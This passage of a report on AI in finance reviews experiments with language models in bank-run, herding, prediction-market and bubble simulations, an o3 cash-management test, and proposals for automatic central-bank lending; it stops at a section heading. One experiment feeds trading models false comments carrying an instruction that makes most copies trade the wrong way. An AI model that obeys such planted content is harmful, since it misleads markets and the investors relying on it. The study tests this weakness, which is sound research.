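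The way the experiment turned answers into actions may explain part of the high failure rate. The models reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software used that probability to decide at random. A depositor who gives a 5% chance in each round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds. The results do not contradict the finding that language models stay when fundamentals are strong, because Fu and colleagues designed their banks so that a run could succeed.

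Their experiment also tested ways of giving depositors a reason to trust one another. When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Members could see how much money the coalition had committed and vote to show outsiders the total. Letting the bank pay individual depositors to stay helped less, with a failure rate of 46%, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. Even with coalitions, the bank failed in nine of the ten runs with the two GPT models.

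## Language models in herding tests and simulated markets

The investors in the fund game chose without seeing one another's decisions, whereas traders in a market can watch and copy one another. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested for this copying in a herding game with 32 professionals from financial institutions in London, and published the results in 2009. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave the same game to four language models.

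### One round of the game

Eight traders deal in a single asset, which is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability. The price starts at 50. Each trader's only private information is a signal, white or blue, that is right 70% of the time. White suggests the asset is worth 100, and blue suggests it is worth 0.

In each period, every trader states whether she would buy, sell or stay out if her signal were white, and if it were blue. A computer then picks one trader, draws her signal and carries out the decision she gave for it. The others see the trade but not the signal. A simulated market-maker adjusts the price before the next period. After eight periods the traders learn what the asset is worth. A buyer earns its value minus the price she paid, and a seller earns the price minus the value.

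Asking for both decisions shows whether the trader uses her signal. If she would buy whichever signal she received, she is ignoring her own evidence, as people do in an information cascade. She is herding if most earlier trades were also purchases, and trading against the majority if most were sales.

Cipriani and Guarino used two kinds of market-maker. The informed market-maker knows that every trader has a signal and raises the price to 70 after one purchase and to 84 after two. These prices include everything the trades reveal, so a trader always does best to follow her own signal. The cautious market-maker assumes there is only a 15% chance that anyone has a signal. It therefore treats most trades as probably random and moves the price much less, although the traders know that nearly all the trades are informed.

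The table applies the game's formulas to the cautious market-maker, assuming that earlier traders followed their signals.

| Purchases minus sales so far | Price | Expected value after a good signal | Expected value after a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 54 | 84 | 49 |
| 2 | 58 | 92 | 69 |
| 3 | 62 | 96 | 83 |

Once purchases lead by two, even a trader with bad news should follow the herd and buy, because she pays 58 for an asset worth 69 on average.

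### What the models did

The figures below come from Hansen and Lee's 2026 revision of the paper. A trader "followed the signal" if she would buy on good news and sell on bad, and "ignored the signal" if she would make the same trade either way.

| | Professionals | Four models, average | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed market-maker: followed the signal | 46% | 61% | 71% | 37% | 98% | 38% |
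| Informed market-maker: ignored the signal | 19% | 9% | 18% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Cautious market-maker: followed the signal | 51% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Cautious market-maker: ignored the signal | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the models followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models fell into cascades in 0% to 9% of decisions. Hansen and Lee give the professionals' cascade rate as around 20%, which is right for the game with the informed market-maker, but the rate in the other game was 12%. When the models ignored their signals, they always traded against the crowd.

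The models included in the average differed widely. With the informed market-maker, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro followed their signals less often than the professionals did. In many of the remaining cases, they would trade if they received one signal but not if they received the other.

In most of their written explanations, the models valued the asset from the signal alone, at 70 after good news and 30 after bad, ignoring what other traders had done. With the cautious market-maker, this shortcut nearly always leads a trader to follow the signal, because the price stays between 30 and 70 unless purchases and sales differ by six. With the informed market-maker, the price reaches 70 after a single purchase, and buying on good news then appears unprofitable under the shortcut. After two purchases the price is 84, and a model using the shortcut sells whatever its signal. This mistake can therefore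 explain both the nearly perfect score with the cautious market-maker and the trades against the crowd with the informed one.

Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify the models' explanations, and it found the shortcut in nearly two-thirds of them. The shortcut was rare only in Llama 3's explanations, which referred more loosely to the asset's likely value. It fits the models' choices well, though the reasons a model states may not be its real ones.

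The models avoided herding largely because they did not learn from other traders, and this cost them money. With the cautious market-maker, herding would have been the best choice in 37% of their decisions, but they never herded. The professionals herded profitably in about 4% of their decisions.

### Teaching the models to herd

A firm that trades for profit would want to tune its models to correct this mistake. To imitate such tuning, Hansen and Lee told the models whenever the theory recommended herding. With the cautious market-maker, the models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from about 4 to 15 lire, the game's fictional currency. They still passed up many chances to herd profitably, and they began making some trades against the crowd that the theory never recommends.

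Guided models usually correct prices faster, but they occasionally leave them far from the asset's true value. Hansen and Lee also simulated longer markets, with 100 trades each, in which every trader behaved like these models. In three-quarters of the markets, the final price was within 0.13 of the true value. In the worst one, it was 99.99 away because a few wrong signals had started a cascade that later traders joined.

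The results also depended on details that should not matter. When Hansen and Lee used red for the good signal and green for the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the wrong trade every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released only months later, was unaffected.

Language models sometimes follow the majority. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment in which researchers assigned each model in a group one of two random letters as its opinion. Nothing favoured either letter, so the models could only go by how many others held each one, and they tended to adopt the more popular letter. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, groups of more than about 30 copies of Llama 3 70B or about 80 copies of GPT-4o were very unlikely to reach agreement, while groups of 1,000 copies of Claude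 3.5 Sonnet still could.

Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also played the herding game, and the majority had little influence on them. One possible explanation is that these models follow the crowd when they have no other information, but neglect it when they have a number to calculate with. Investors sometimes have no other information, for example when markets move without news.

### Making the same mistake without copying

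In the herding game, a computer draws each trader's signal separately, so a model that ignores other traders still acts on evidence that nobody else has. A real fund would often use the model to produce the signal, by having it read a company's results or a central banker's speech. If every fund's model misreads the speech in the same way, the funds will all make the same bad trade without watching one another. This would be correlated behaviour rather than herding. Hansen and Lee acknowledge the possibility, but their experiment cannot measure it.

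Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models make the same mistakes in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. In a prediction market, people bet on what is true or what will happen, and the price combines their opinions. The market works best when their errors are independent and cancel out. The researchers had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between any two copies' errors was about 0.70, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail on the same questions.

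They convert this figure into the number of independent forecasters who would be equally useful:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

Adding copies hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, and that limit is also about 1.4. In tests, markets with 40 copies were no more accurate than markets with five. The market with ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

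Copying cannot explain this result, because the models' errors were correlated even when they answered on their own, without seeing a market price. The average correlation was 0.68 between two runs of the same model and 0.40 between models from four different developers. At a correlation of 0.40, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Buying from several suppliers therefore helps, but ten funds with ten different suppliers would still have much less variety than their number suggests. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or specialist, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. The personas in the simulated interest-rate committee may have added some variety in the same way.

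Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference training, a late stage of development in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. They compared the same models before and after this stage. In the largest, with 70 billion parameters, the correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.47 to 0.75, while forecasting accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. A bank choosing a model would notice the higher accuracy but not the greater overlap in errors.

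The exact figures probably do not carry over to financial markets. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, on which models trained on the same websites are especially likely to give the same false answer. People's errors would also be correlated, because some questions are harder than others. Without a human comparison, a correlation of 0.70 does not show that models are more alike than analysts who went to the same business schools and read the same newspapers.

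### A market that knows the right price

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what happens to prices when similar models trade with one another. Their simulated market has a single asset and runs for 100 rounds. The asset's true value is $100 at first, jumps to $120 in round 33 and falls to $90 in round 66. Some traders are language models. The others, called noise traders, buy and sell at random. Each round the price moves in proportion to the difference between purchases and sales:

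new price = old price + price impact × (purchases − sales) / number of traders

The models receive the current price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and a roughly accurate estimate of the true value. Each market uses copies of only one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The researchers raised the models' share of the traders from zero to 100% and measured the average gap between price and true value.

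With all three models, the gap shrank steadily as their share of the market grew. When language models made up the whole market, the gap was still about $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet. Sonnet, the most capable of the three on general tests, did worst because it traded most cautiously when the price was wrong. The models' similarity helps in this market because they all push the price towards the same, correct value. But they are given an estimate of that value and do not have to work it out, which makes the test easier in an important respect.

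In another version, every trader received eight comments on the market in each round. When the comments were mixed, the models still tracked the value better than noise traders. In the hostile version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and recommended using a lower one.

Suppose the price is $100 and the value has just risen to $120. A model that treats the comments as accurate lowers the estimate from $120 to between about $92 and $96. It then sells at $100 when it should buy, and so do all the other copies. With such comments, the gap between price and value grew with the models' share of the market. In a market of only language models, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders. The share of trades in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

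Ross and colleagues deliberately gave everyone the same false comments, so the experiment shows how much damage a shared error can do, but not how often language models would make one. The comments also included an instruction, so the result partly measures how readily the models follow instructions. Human traders who received the same eight comments every round might have sold too.

### Are better models more alike?

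The paper's title goes further than saying that shared errors are dangerous, and its claim is based on a separate test. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they calculated how much of its trading the gap explained, removed that part and compared the remainder, which reflects how the models respond to everything else.

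These remaining parts were more alike in pairs of capable models than in pairs of weak ones. Pairs made by the same company did not differ significantly from pairs made by different companies. If capable models from rival companies behave this similarly, a rule that requires banks to use different suppliers would be less effective than intended.

The similarity also limits how much variety a larger group can provide. In the researchers' data, the remaining part of one model's trades had a variance of 0.021. If the models were independent, the average of ten would have a variance of 0.002, and adding more would push it towards zero. Because they are correlated, the variance of the average cannot fall below 0.010, about half that of a single model.

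The evidence that capability causes the similarity is weaker. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not 21 separate observations. Weak models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation even if their underlying judgement is the same. The remaining parts are not necessarily mistakes, since a trader can have good reasons to consider volatility or an analyst's opinion. Ross and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and others, which found roughly 60% agreement on wrong answers. They also cite a study in which such agreement rises with capability. Both studies support the general pattern but do not show how large it is in financial markets.

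### A market that makes forecasts come true

In Ross and colleagues' market, the true value does not depend on what the traders believe. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market in which prices depend almost entirely on expectations. They repeated an experiment that Cars Hommes, one of the paper's co-authors, and others had run with people in 2008. Six forecasters advise pension funds for 50 periods. They predict the price of an asset, and their predictions determine how much the funds buy:

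price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. An investor who holds the asset for its dividends should pay 3 / 0.05 = 60. If all six forecasters predict 60, the price is 60. But if all six predict 200, the price is 193, so a shared mistake looks almost correct. Forecasters earn points for being close to the actual price, and nothing if they miss by more than 7.

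Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models. Five came from OpenAI, including GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 mini, and three from Google, including Gemini 3 Flash. The other seven were open models based on work by Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and the research institute Ai2. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value of 60, for at least three periods in a row. When all six forecasters used the same model, the results fell into three broad groups. Some weaker models produced no bubbles, but their forecasts did not fit the theory of rational expectations either. Some of the most advanced models settled on the asset's value. Other models produced bubbles much like those of human participants.

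Markets with a mixture of models were less predictable. With the same combination of models, the price could settle near 60 in one run and go through repeated bubbles in another, without any outside shock. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the forecasters used models that produced bubbles on their own.

A simplified example shows how a minority can do this. Suppose four forecasters know that the asset is worth 60 and predict 60, while two expect a rise and predict 90. The average forecast is 70 and the price is 69.5. The four miss the price by 9.5 and earn nothing, while a forecast of 70 would have earned almost the maximum. If they learn from this and predict 70 next time, and the other two predict 100, the price rises to 79. Each adjustment makes the next one more profitable, which is strategic complementarity again.

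Saxena and colleagues observed this kind of adaptation. Advanced models that had settled on 60 by themselves began to follow trends when other forecasters did. Gemini 3 Flash appeared to reason about what the others would predict, which raised its earnings and made the price more volatile. A bank that tested the model alone would see steady forecasts, and the mixed market might look calm to a supervisor who ran it only once. Fu and colleagues likewise conclude from their bank runs that individually capable models do not automatically form a safe financial system.

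The game encourages bubbles because it rewards forecasters only for predicting the price, not for knowing the asset's value. No player can profit by selling the asset short at 300 and waiting for the price to fall. Pension funds that hold shares for decades have more reason to care about value, but a fund manager whose clients check returns every quarter has an incentive much like the one in the game.

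Other simulations have also given conflicting results about bubbles. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models mostly traded close to the asset's true value in a type of market where people usually create bubbles, and their final wealth varied less than people's. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), fourteen more recent models behaved more like people. They expected recent price trends to continue and showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. They also acted on their beliefs more consistently than human investors, so their biases affected prices more directly. Changing the models' instructions could change these habits considerably.

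### When similar models help

Two conditions reconcile these results. Similar models improve prices if the information they share is correct and they profit from valuing the asset correctly. Ross and colleagues' basic market meets both conditions. The false comments violate the first, and the forecasting market violates the second because a trader there earns most by predicting the other traders. In either case, a larger share of similar or adaptable models can increase the damage.

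Hansen and Lee's game gives traders independent signals and pays them according to the asset's value, so it mostly tests whether the models copy other traders. The models rarely herded, which is reassuring about copying but is little evidence of how they would behave in a market where they also interpret the news. The result may not hold for newer models either, since the advanced models in *Machine Spirits* paid close attention to other traders, whereas those in the herding game mostly ignored them.

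The age of the models matters for all these studies:

| Study | Main models tested | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Nova Pro | April 2024 to February 2025 |
| Begin and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Tulu 3 with up to 70 billion | 2024 |
| Saxena and colleagues | 15 models, from Qwen2.5 7B to Gemini 3 Flash | 2024 to late 2025 |
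| Ross and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2025 to early 2026 |

All the models tested are older than Claude Fable 5, the model that customers lost access to in June 2026. Many were also small or cheap versions, which researchers choose because a simulated market needs thousands of answers. A bank might choose them for the same reason, but it would probably use a stronger model for a large trade.

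### Do models become more alike under stress?

Some of the most serious warnings about AI in finance assume systems that behave differently in quiet times will behave alike in a crisis. The deference under stress in Nagaraj and Lee's model is one example. If the assumption is right, a supervisor who relies on measurements from quiet times will overestimate how much variety remains in a crisis. By Begin and colleagues' formula, ten traders with an error correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.6 independent traders. If the correlation rises to 0.7 in a crisis, they are equivalent to only 1.4.

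None of these experiments tests the assumption that similarity grows as conditions worsen. Hansen and Lee varied how the market-maker set prices, but did not compare calm and stressed conditions. Ross and colleagues supplied the false comments throughout the simulation, so they could not observe such a change. Their 64 scenarios included different levels of volatility, but they calculated a single correlation for each pair of models across all the scenarios. The bubbles in *Machine Spirits* arose without any shock.

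The indirect evidence is mixed on whether language models would herd in a crisis. The experiment with random letters suggests that models follow a majority when they lack evidence of their own, and reliable evidence is often scarce in a crisis. But identical language models in the fund game disagreed most when the right choice depended on what others would do, as it typically does in a crisis.

Researchers could test the assumption with existing methods, by giving several current models the same trading decisions with calm and stressed market data and checking whether the models' errors become more correlated under stress. In half of the trials, they would also show the models what other traders had done. If the correlation rose only in those trials, deference would be the likely cause, and supervisors could try to limit how much the systems see of one another's decisions. If it rose in all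 the trials, the models would be responding to the stressed data in the same way, and hiding other traders' decisions would not help.

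## Automatic central bank support for crises at machine speed

AI systems could make runs more dangerous simply by acting faster than people while the central bank does not, even if the systems do not become more alike under stress. This is part of Danielsson and Uthemann's argument in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, which uses a mathematical model of a run to work out what AI changes. In this and later work, they conclude that central banks should commit in advance to lending automatically.

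### A race to leave

In the model, many investors, such as banks and funds, each decide whether to run or stay. The system collapses if the share who run exceeds θ, which measures the system's strength. Nobody knows θ exactly, but each investor has a private estimate of it, and investors may also have some information in common.

Let *b* be what an investor receives if she stays and the system survives, and *c* what she gives up by staying. She stays if she thinks the chance of survival is at least *c*/*b*. A share μ of the investors use AI and always get out in time if they decide to run. Of the human investors who decide to run, only a fraction *p* manage it. A crisis then occurs whenever θ is below

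θ* = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

The first factor is the minimum chance of survival that investors require to stay. The term in brackets is the share of investors who would get out in time if everyone tried to leave.

The formula comes from the case of an investor whose private estimate leaves her undecided about whether to run. She cannot tell whether other investors' estimates are higher or lower than hers, so to her the share who want to run is equally likely to be anything from none to all. If they can all get out in time, the chance that fewer than θ of them run is θ, and she is undecided when θ equals *c*/*b*. If only half can get out in time, a system half as strong has the same chance of surviving, so the threshold halves.

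The table sets *c*/*b* at 0.6 and *p* at 0.5.

| Share of investors using AI | The system fails if it cannot survive the loss of |
|---|---|
| None | 30% of investors |
| Half | 45% of investors |
| All | 60% of investors |

A system that can survive losing half its investors is safe in the first two rows and fails in the third, even though the AI investors are no more pessimistic than the human ones. With human investors, the system survived partly because some who wanted to leave were too slow, and they bore the risk.

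The collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021 shows that reacting slowly can be expensive. According to Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted first and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura were the slowest and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

The formula exaggerates the effect of AI where contracts limit how fast money can leave. A computer can decide within a second to withdraw a deposit, but if the deposit requires 30 days' notice, the bank still has 30 days before it must pay.

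### Calmer days and worse crises

AI may also give investors more accurate estimates of θ, which has a different effect. Suppose all investors use AI, so the threshold is 60%. The next table shows how many run when their private estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points, and how many run when they are typically off by 2.

| Share of investors the system can lose | Rough estimates | Precise estimates |
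|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% run, no crisis | Almost nobody runs |
| 50% | 77% run, crisis | Almost everybody runs |

A small shock might leave the system at 70%, where investors with precise estimates stay and may buy what others are selling. A larger shock might leave it at 50%, where nearly all of these investors run. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) sum this up in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* by saying that AI "lowers volatility and fattens tails". They worry that a central bank would see only the calmer markets and conclude that AI was making the system safer.

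Greater precision leaves the threshold at 60%, but greater speed raises it, which makes crises more frequent. When common data are precise, both calm and a run can be possible. The standard version of such a game has only one outcome if the typical error of the private estimates is below about 2.5 times the square of the typical error in the common data. If the common data are typically off by 10 percentage points (0.1), the private estimates must be accurate to within 2.5 points. If the error in the common data is halved, the private estimates must be four times as accurate.

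AI systems can also influence one another through prices. Danielsson describes how one system withdraws cash and moves the market, and how others treat that movement as information and follow. If the systems keep learning, they may develop reactions to one another that no supervisor has seen.

All this is theory. Nobody has measured how much sooner AI investors would leave in a real run, or what share of the money they would control.

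### A language model as cash manager

Danielsson writes that the treasury, the department that manages a bank's cash, is already one of the largest users of AI in banks. He gives no figures, and adoption surveys show that banks often use AI without giving it much authority. But treasury decisions matter more than most in a run, because they determine whether a bank keeps lending to other banks.

*AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, tests whether a general-purpose language model could manage the cash a bank uses for payments. Large banks pay one another through systems that settle each payment immediately and in full. A cash manager with too little money in the system must delay payments, while one with too much ties up collateral that the bank could use elsewhere.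 Aldasoro and Desai described three such situations to o3, a 2025 OpenAI model with no special training in payments, and repeated each test ten times.

| Situation | Usual answer | Times given |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, an urgent $10 payment possible in the next period | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next period | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
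| Choose how much cash to start with, given likely incoming payments and a probable urgent $10 payment | Start with $5 | 8 of 10 |

The answers were consistent but not always well reasoned. In the second situation, if the expected $2 arrives, the bank can send the $2 payment and still have $10 left. If the money does not arrive, the bank cannot cover the urgent payment, whichever of the two other payments it has sent. Aldasoro and Desai also describe this answer as not fully optimal.

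In the third situation, $5 is the cheapest choice, but the model underestimated the chance of having to borrow later. It arrived at 0.045% by considering only the case in which both incoming payments fail to arrive. The bank would be short if even one failed, and under the scenario's probabilities the chance of that is about 1.8%, forty times the model's estimate. A manager who checked only the decision would have missed the error.

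The first answer stayed the same in all ten runs, even when the researchers lowered the chance of an urgent payment from 50% to 0.5%. Such caution could be a problem if every bank shared it. If Bank A holds back payments to Bank B, Bank B has less cash and more reason to hold back its own payments. The trial had only one agent, so it could not show this. Payment Expert (2026) reports that an International Monetary Fund paper warns that agents could act in unison if they rely on similar models and signals, though the paper considers their use in payments still experimental.

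In a further test, an OpenAI agent completed an online questionnaire about cash management on its own. It tended to ask for human intervention when something looked wrong, for example when a client who normally transferred $1 million to $5 million ordered several transfers of $50 million. None of the scenarios involved a financial crisis. Aldasoro and Desai recommend keeping a person involved in high-stakes decisions, whereas Danielsson and Uthemann expect competition to push people out of such decisions, because a firm that waits for human approval will be slower than its rivals.

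### Why the central bank would have to hurry

Bank runs had already become fast without AI agents. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. By the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, customers were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more. The bank had struggled to move enough collateral to the Federal Reserve in time to borrow against it. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Fed Governor Michael Barr warned on 16 November that automated agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond.

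Danielsson expects AI systems to react to news within seconds and to withdraw cash within minutes or hours, while help from the authorities takes days or weeks. In the example with AI investors, the system can survive the loss of 50% of its investors, and the threshold is 60%, so they run. If they know that the central bank can lend enough, quickly enough, for the system to survive the loss of 65%, they stay, and the central bank may not have to lend anything, but if they expect the loans only after two days of meetings, they run immediately.

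Private adoption of AI puts pressure on the central bank to automate too. A private system that anticipates the official response may run because it predicts that help will come too late. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that a central bank's preparations affect how likely a crisis is as well as how well the bank handles one. They also expect the central bank to fall behind because, unlike a private firm, it doesn't lose profits to competitors if it avoids AI.

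A 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre questions whether existing safeguards will still work. International rules require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. This gives the authorities time to act, unless AI systems withdraw the same amount in an afternoon.

Committees cause only part of the delay. Banks in good standing can already borrow from the Fed or the European Central Bank on request, usually overnight, if they have collateral in place. Silicon Valley Bank might have lasted longer if it had prepared its collateral beforehand, which requires no AI. The argument for automation is stronger for institutions that can't borrow this way. Since 2025 the Bank of England has had a facility that can lend to pension funds and insurers against government bonds, but officials decide when to open it.

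### Lending that opens by itself

Danielsson and Uthemann propose two kinds of automatic support. In the simpler kind, the central bank publishes a trigger, and lending opens without human intervention when a market indicator reaches it. Banks, and possibly large non-banks in important markets, could borrow cash or securities. In the more ambitious kind, which they call a strategic AI facility, the central bank's AI system compares possible interventions during a crisis and carries out the best one, automatically or under human supervision.

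They do not specify a trigger, so the following terms are invented.

| Term | Setting |
|---|---|
| What the central bank measures | The latest price of a long-term government bond, normally £100 |
| When lending opens | The price reaches £92, which is 8% lower |
| Who can borrow | Banks and funds that supervisors have approved beforehand |
| How much | 90% of the bond's price, or £82.80 per bond at the opening |
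| Cost | 1 percentage point above the central bank's policy rate, for one week |

Suppose the price has dropped to £93, and a bank with ten million of these bonds needs £500 million in cash. Without the facility, the bank may sell immediately because it fears that other banks will sell first and drive the price to £80. With the facility, it can wait because it knows that at £92 it can borrow the whole sum against about six million bonds.

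The rule also discourages speculation. A trader who sells borrowed bonds at £93 and buys them back at £80 earns £13 on each. If the facility stops forced sales at £92, he can expect to earn only about £1, perhaps too little to cover his costs. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) gives this as the main argument for announcing the trigger. If private systems know how far prices must fall before the central bank steps in, they will not coordinate on strategies that need a larger fall to be profitable.

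This works only if the price is falling because holders need cash. If investors have decided that higher inflation makes the bond worth £80, lending against it will not keep the price at £92.

### Official AI that questions private AI

The strategic facility would need to predict how banks and funds will react. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore want direct links that let the authority's AI query private systems about how they would respond to a hypothetical situation. They suggest building on a 2024 Bank of England exercise in which firms could adjust their strategies as a simulated crisis developed.

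For example, an authority might ask ten banks' systems how they would respond to a 5% fall in bond prices and find that together they would sell £6 billion. It estimates that these sales would lower prices by another 3%, so it asks about an 8% fall. If the systems would then sell a further £8 billion, the first round of sales would trigger a larger one. No bank could discover this by testing only its own system. The danger in the flash crash of 2010 also came from how different firms' programs reacted to one another.

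The answers may be a poor guide to a real crisis. Danielsson himself says that the reactions of firms and authorities stay hidden until stress occurs, and identical language models gave different answers in the mutual fund experiment. A bank could also adjust its system to give reassuring answers, and if it receives ten questions about one kind of bond, it can guess what worries the authority.

Authorities would also need capable AI of their own. Danielsson and Uthemann's recommendations, summarised in VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability*, include outsourcing critical AI functions to private suppliers. They prefer domestic suppliers because these give the authority more control. In his 2026 slides, Danielsson expects most authorities to end up with the same few models as the firms they supervise. He cites the Bank of Korea as an exception because it uses a domestic model on its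 own platform.

Several authorities could use federated learning to share knowledge without sharing confidential data. Each trains a model on its own records and passes on only the numerical weights, which the authorities combine into a common model. Danielsson and Uthemann think it is practically impossible to recover the records from the weights. This seems too confident, because researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in 2019 that they could reconstruct training images and text from the updates that participants exchange in some forms of this training.

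### False alarms and missed crises

Even an accurate trigger would mostly give false alarms, because crises are rare. Danielsson often says that banks put survival before profit on perhaps one day in a thousand. Suppose a trigger detects 95% of such days and goes off by mistake on 1% of the others. In a thousand days it would give about ten false alarms and at most one correct alarm.

A false alarm is harmless if nobody needs to borrow and investors ignore it. But investors may take the facility's opening as a sign that a crisis has begun and withdraw money they would otherwise have left. During the run on TerraUSD, holders reacted similarly to a signal that contained little information. Setting the trigger at a 12% fall instead of 8% would reduce false alarms but would also delay help in a real crisis.

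A trigger may also be tied to the wrong market. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, American government bond prices rose sharply as investors looked for safety, so a trigger based on falling bond prices would not have activated. This is awkward for Danielsson and Uthemann, who argue that crises start where the authorities are not looking. The central bank could add triggers for deposits, lending rates between banks and other markets, but each would produce false alarms of its own. The strategic facility would rely on an AI system's judgement instead of a fixed list of indicators, but Danielsson and Uthemann consider AI least reliable in unfamiliar crises.

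### Gaming and reckless borrowing

A bank that knows the trigger may try to set it off. Suppose the bond trades at £92.40, and the bank that needs £500 million for a week would have to pay 6 percentage points above the policy rate in the market. Borrowing from the facility at 1 point above the policy rate would save it about £480,000. If the bank can push the price below £92 by selling £20 million of bonds at a 0.5% discount, the sale costs it only £100,000.

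Danielsson accepts that a badly designed facility invites gaming. The central bank could make manipulation more expensive by basing the trigger on the average price over half an hour, but this would delay lending, and speed was the reason for automating it. A secret trigger would be harder to exploit but would do less to prevent a run, since banks cannot rely on help they do not know about. An attacker could also spread a convincing fake report that a bank is failing or disable the payment system through which the loans must flow.

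The more lasting danger is that banks take greater risks because they expect the loans, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a bank keeps £500 million in cash for emergencies, when bonds would earn it 1 percentage point more, or £5 million a year. An emergency loan of the same size from the facility costs about £100,000 a week more than borrowing at the policy rate. The bank will be tempted to buy the bonds and rely on the facility. If every bank does so and the facility is then withdrawn, the system will be weaker than it was before the facility existed.

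Danielsson and Uthemann reply that the central bank can set collateral requirements beforehand and lend less than the collateral is worth. Danielsson adds that a trigger at a large price fall keeps moral hazard low, presumably because banks bear the losses up to that point. These safeguards limit the central bank's losses and discourage banks from holding risky bonds, but they do little to make banks keep cash. A minimum cash requirement or an annual fee for access would encourage that more directly. The Reserve Bank of Australia charged such a fee for a comparable commitment until 2022, but the fee was well under 1% a year, too low to outweigh the saving in this example.

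### Who is responsible for the loan

Officials normally check whether a borrower is sound before making an emergency loan. A price trigger provides no information about this, and supervisors' earlier approval may be out of date. If the central bank lends £82.80 against a bond, and the borrower then fails and the bond falls to £75, the public loses £7.80 per bond on a loan that nobody assessed on the day it was made.

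Danielsson and Uthemann think requiring human approval may make a crisis more likely, because private systems will expect a delay. They allow for a person to supervise the strategic facility and step in, but they also argue that people cannot effectively oversee AI working at machine speed, which casts doubt on that safeguard. They point out that when a private firm's AI causes harm, it may be impossible to say whether the firm, its executives, the supplier or the developers were responsible. The same problem would arise with the central bank's own AI.

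A published trigger does better in this respect because legislators can debate it in advance and the officials who chose its level can defend it afterwards. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, supports this part of the proposal on different grounds. He argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate what the agents will do. Central banks have often left their intentions vague so that banks would not count on a rescue. Brunnermeier recommends that they be less vague and use simpler, more robust rules. But he also wants separate markets in which people could carry on if the automated ones failed. This differs from giving the central bank an AI system that acts strategically.

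As a compromise, the trigger could open lending for one day, up to a fixed total, with a committee's approval required for anything more. Officials would have time to check the borrowers and would be accountable for the decision to continue. TerraUSD's program, by contrast, kept creating Luna for days while its price collapsed. But if banks expect the committee to refuse on the second day, they may still run on the first, so the automatic lending would have to be large enough to meet their funding needs through the crisis.

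## The Bank of England's herding simulations and market-wide controls

Emergency lending gives investors a reason to stay but doesn't change their trading systems. The Bank of England is also studying ways to restrain those systems, from market-wide trading halts to changes in AI agents' objectives. It has not yet published results showing which of these work, so arguments for or against each rely mostly on past crashes and simple arithmetic.

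### From "wait and see" to kill switches

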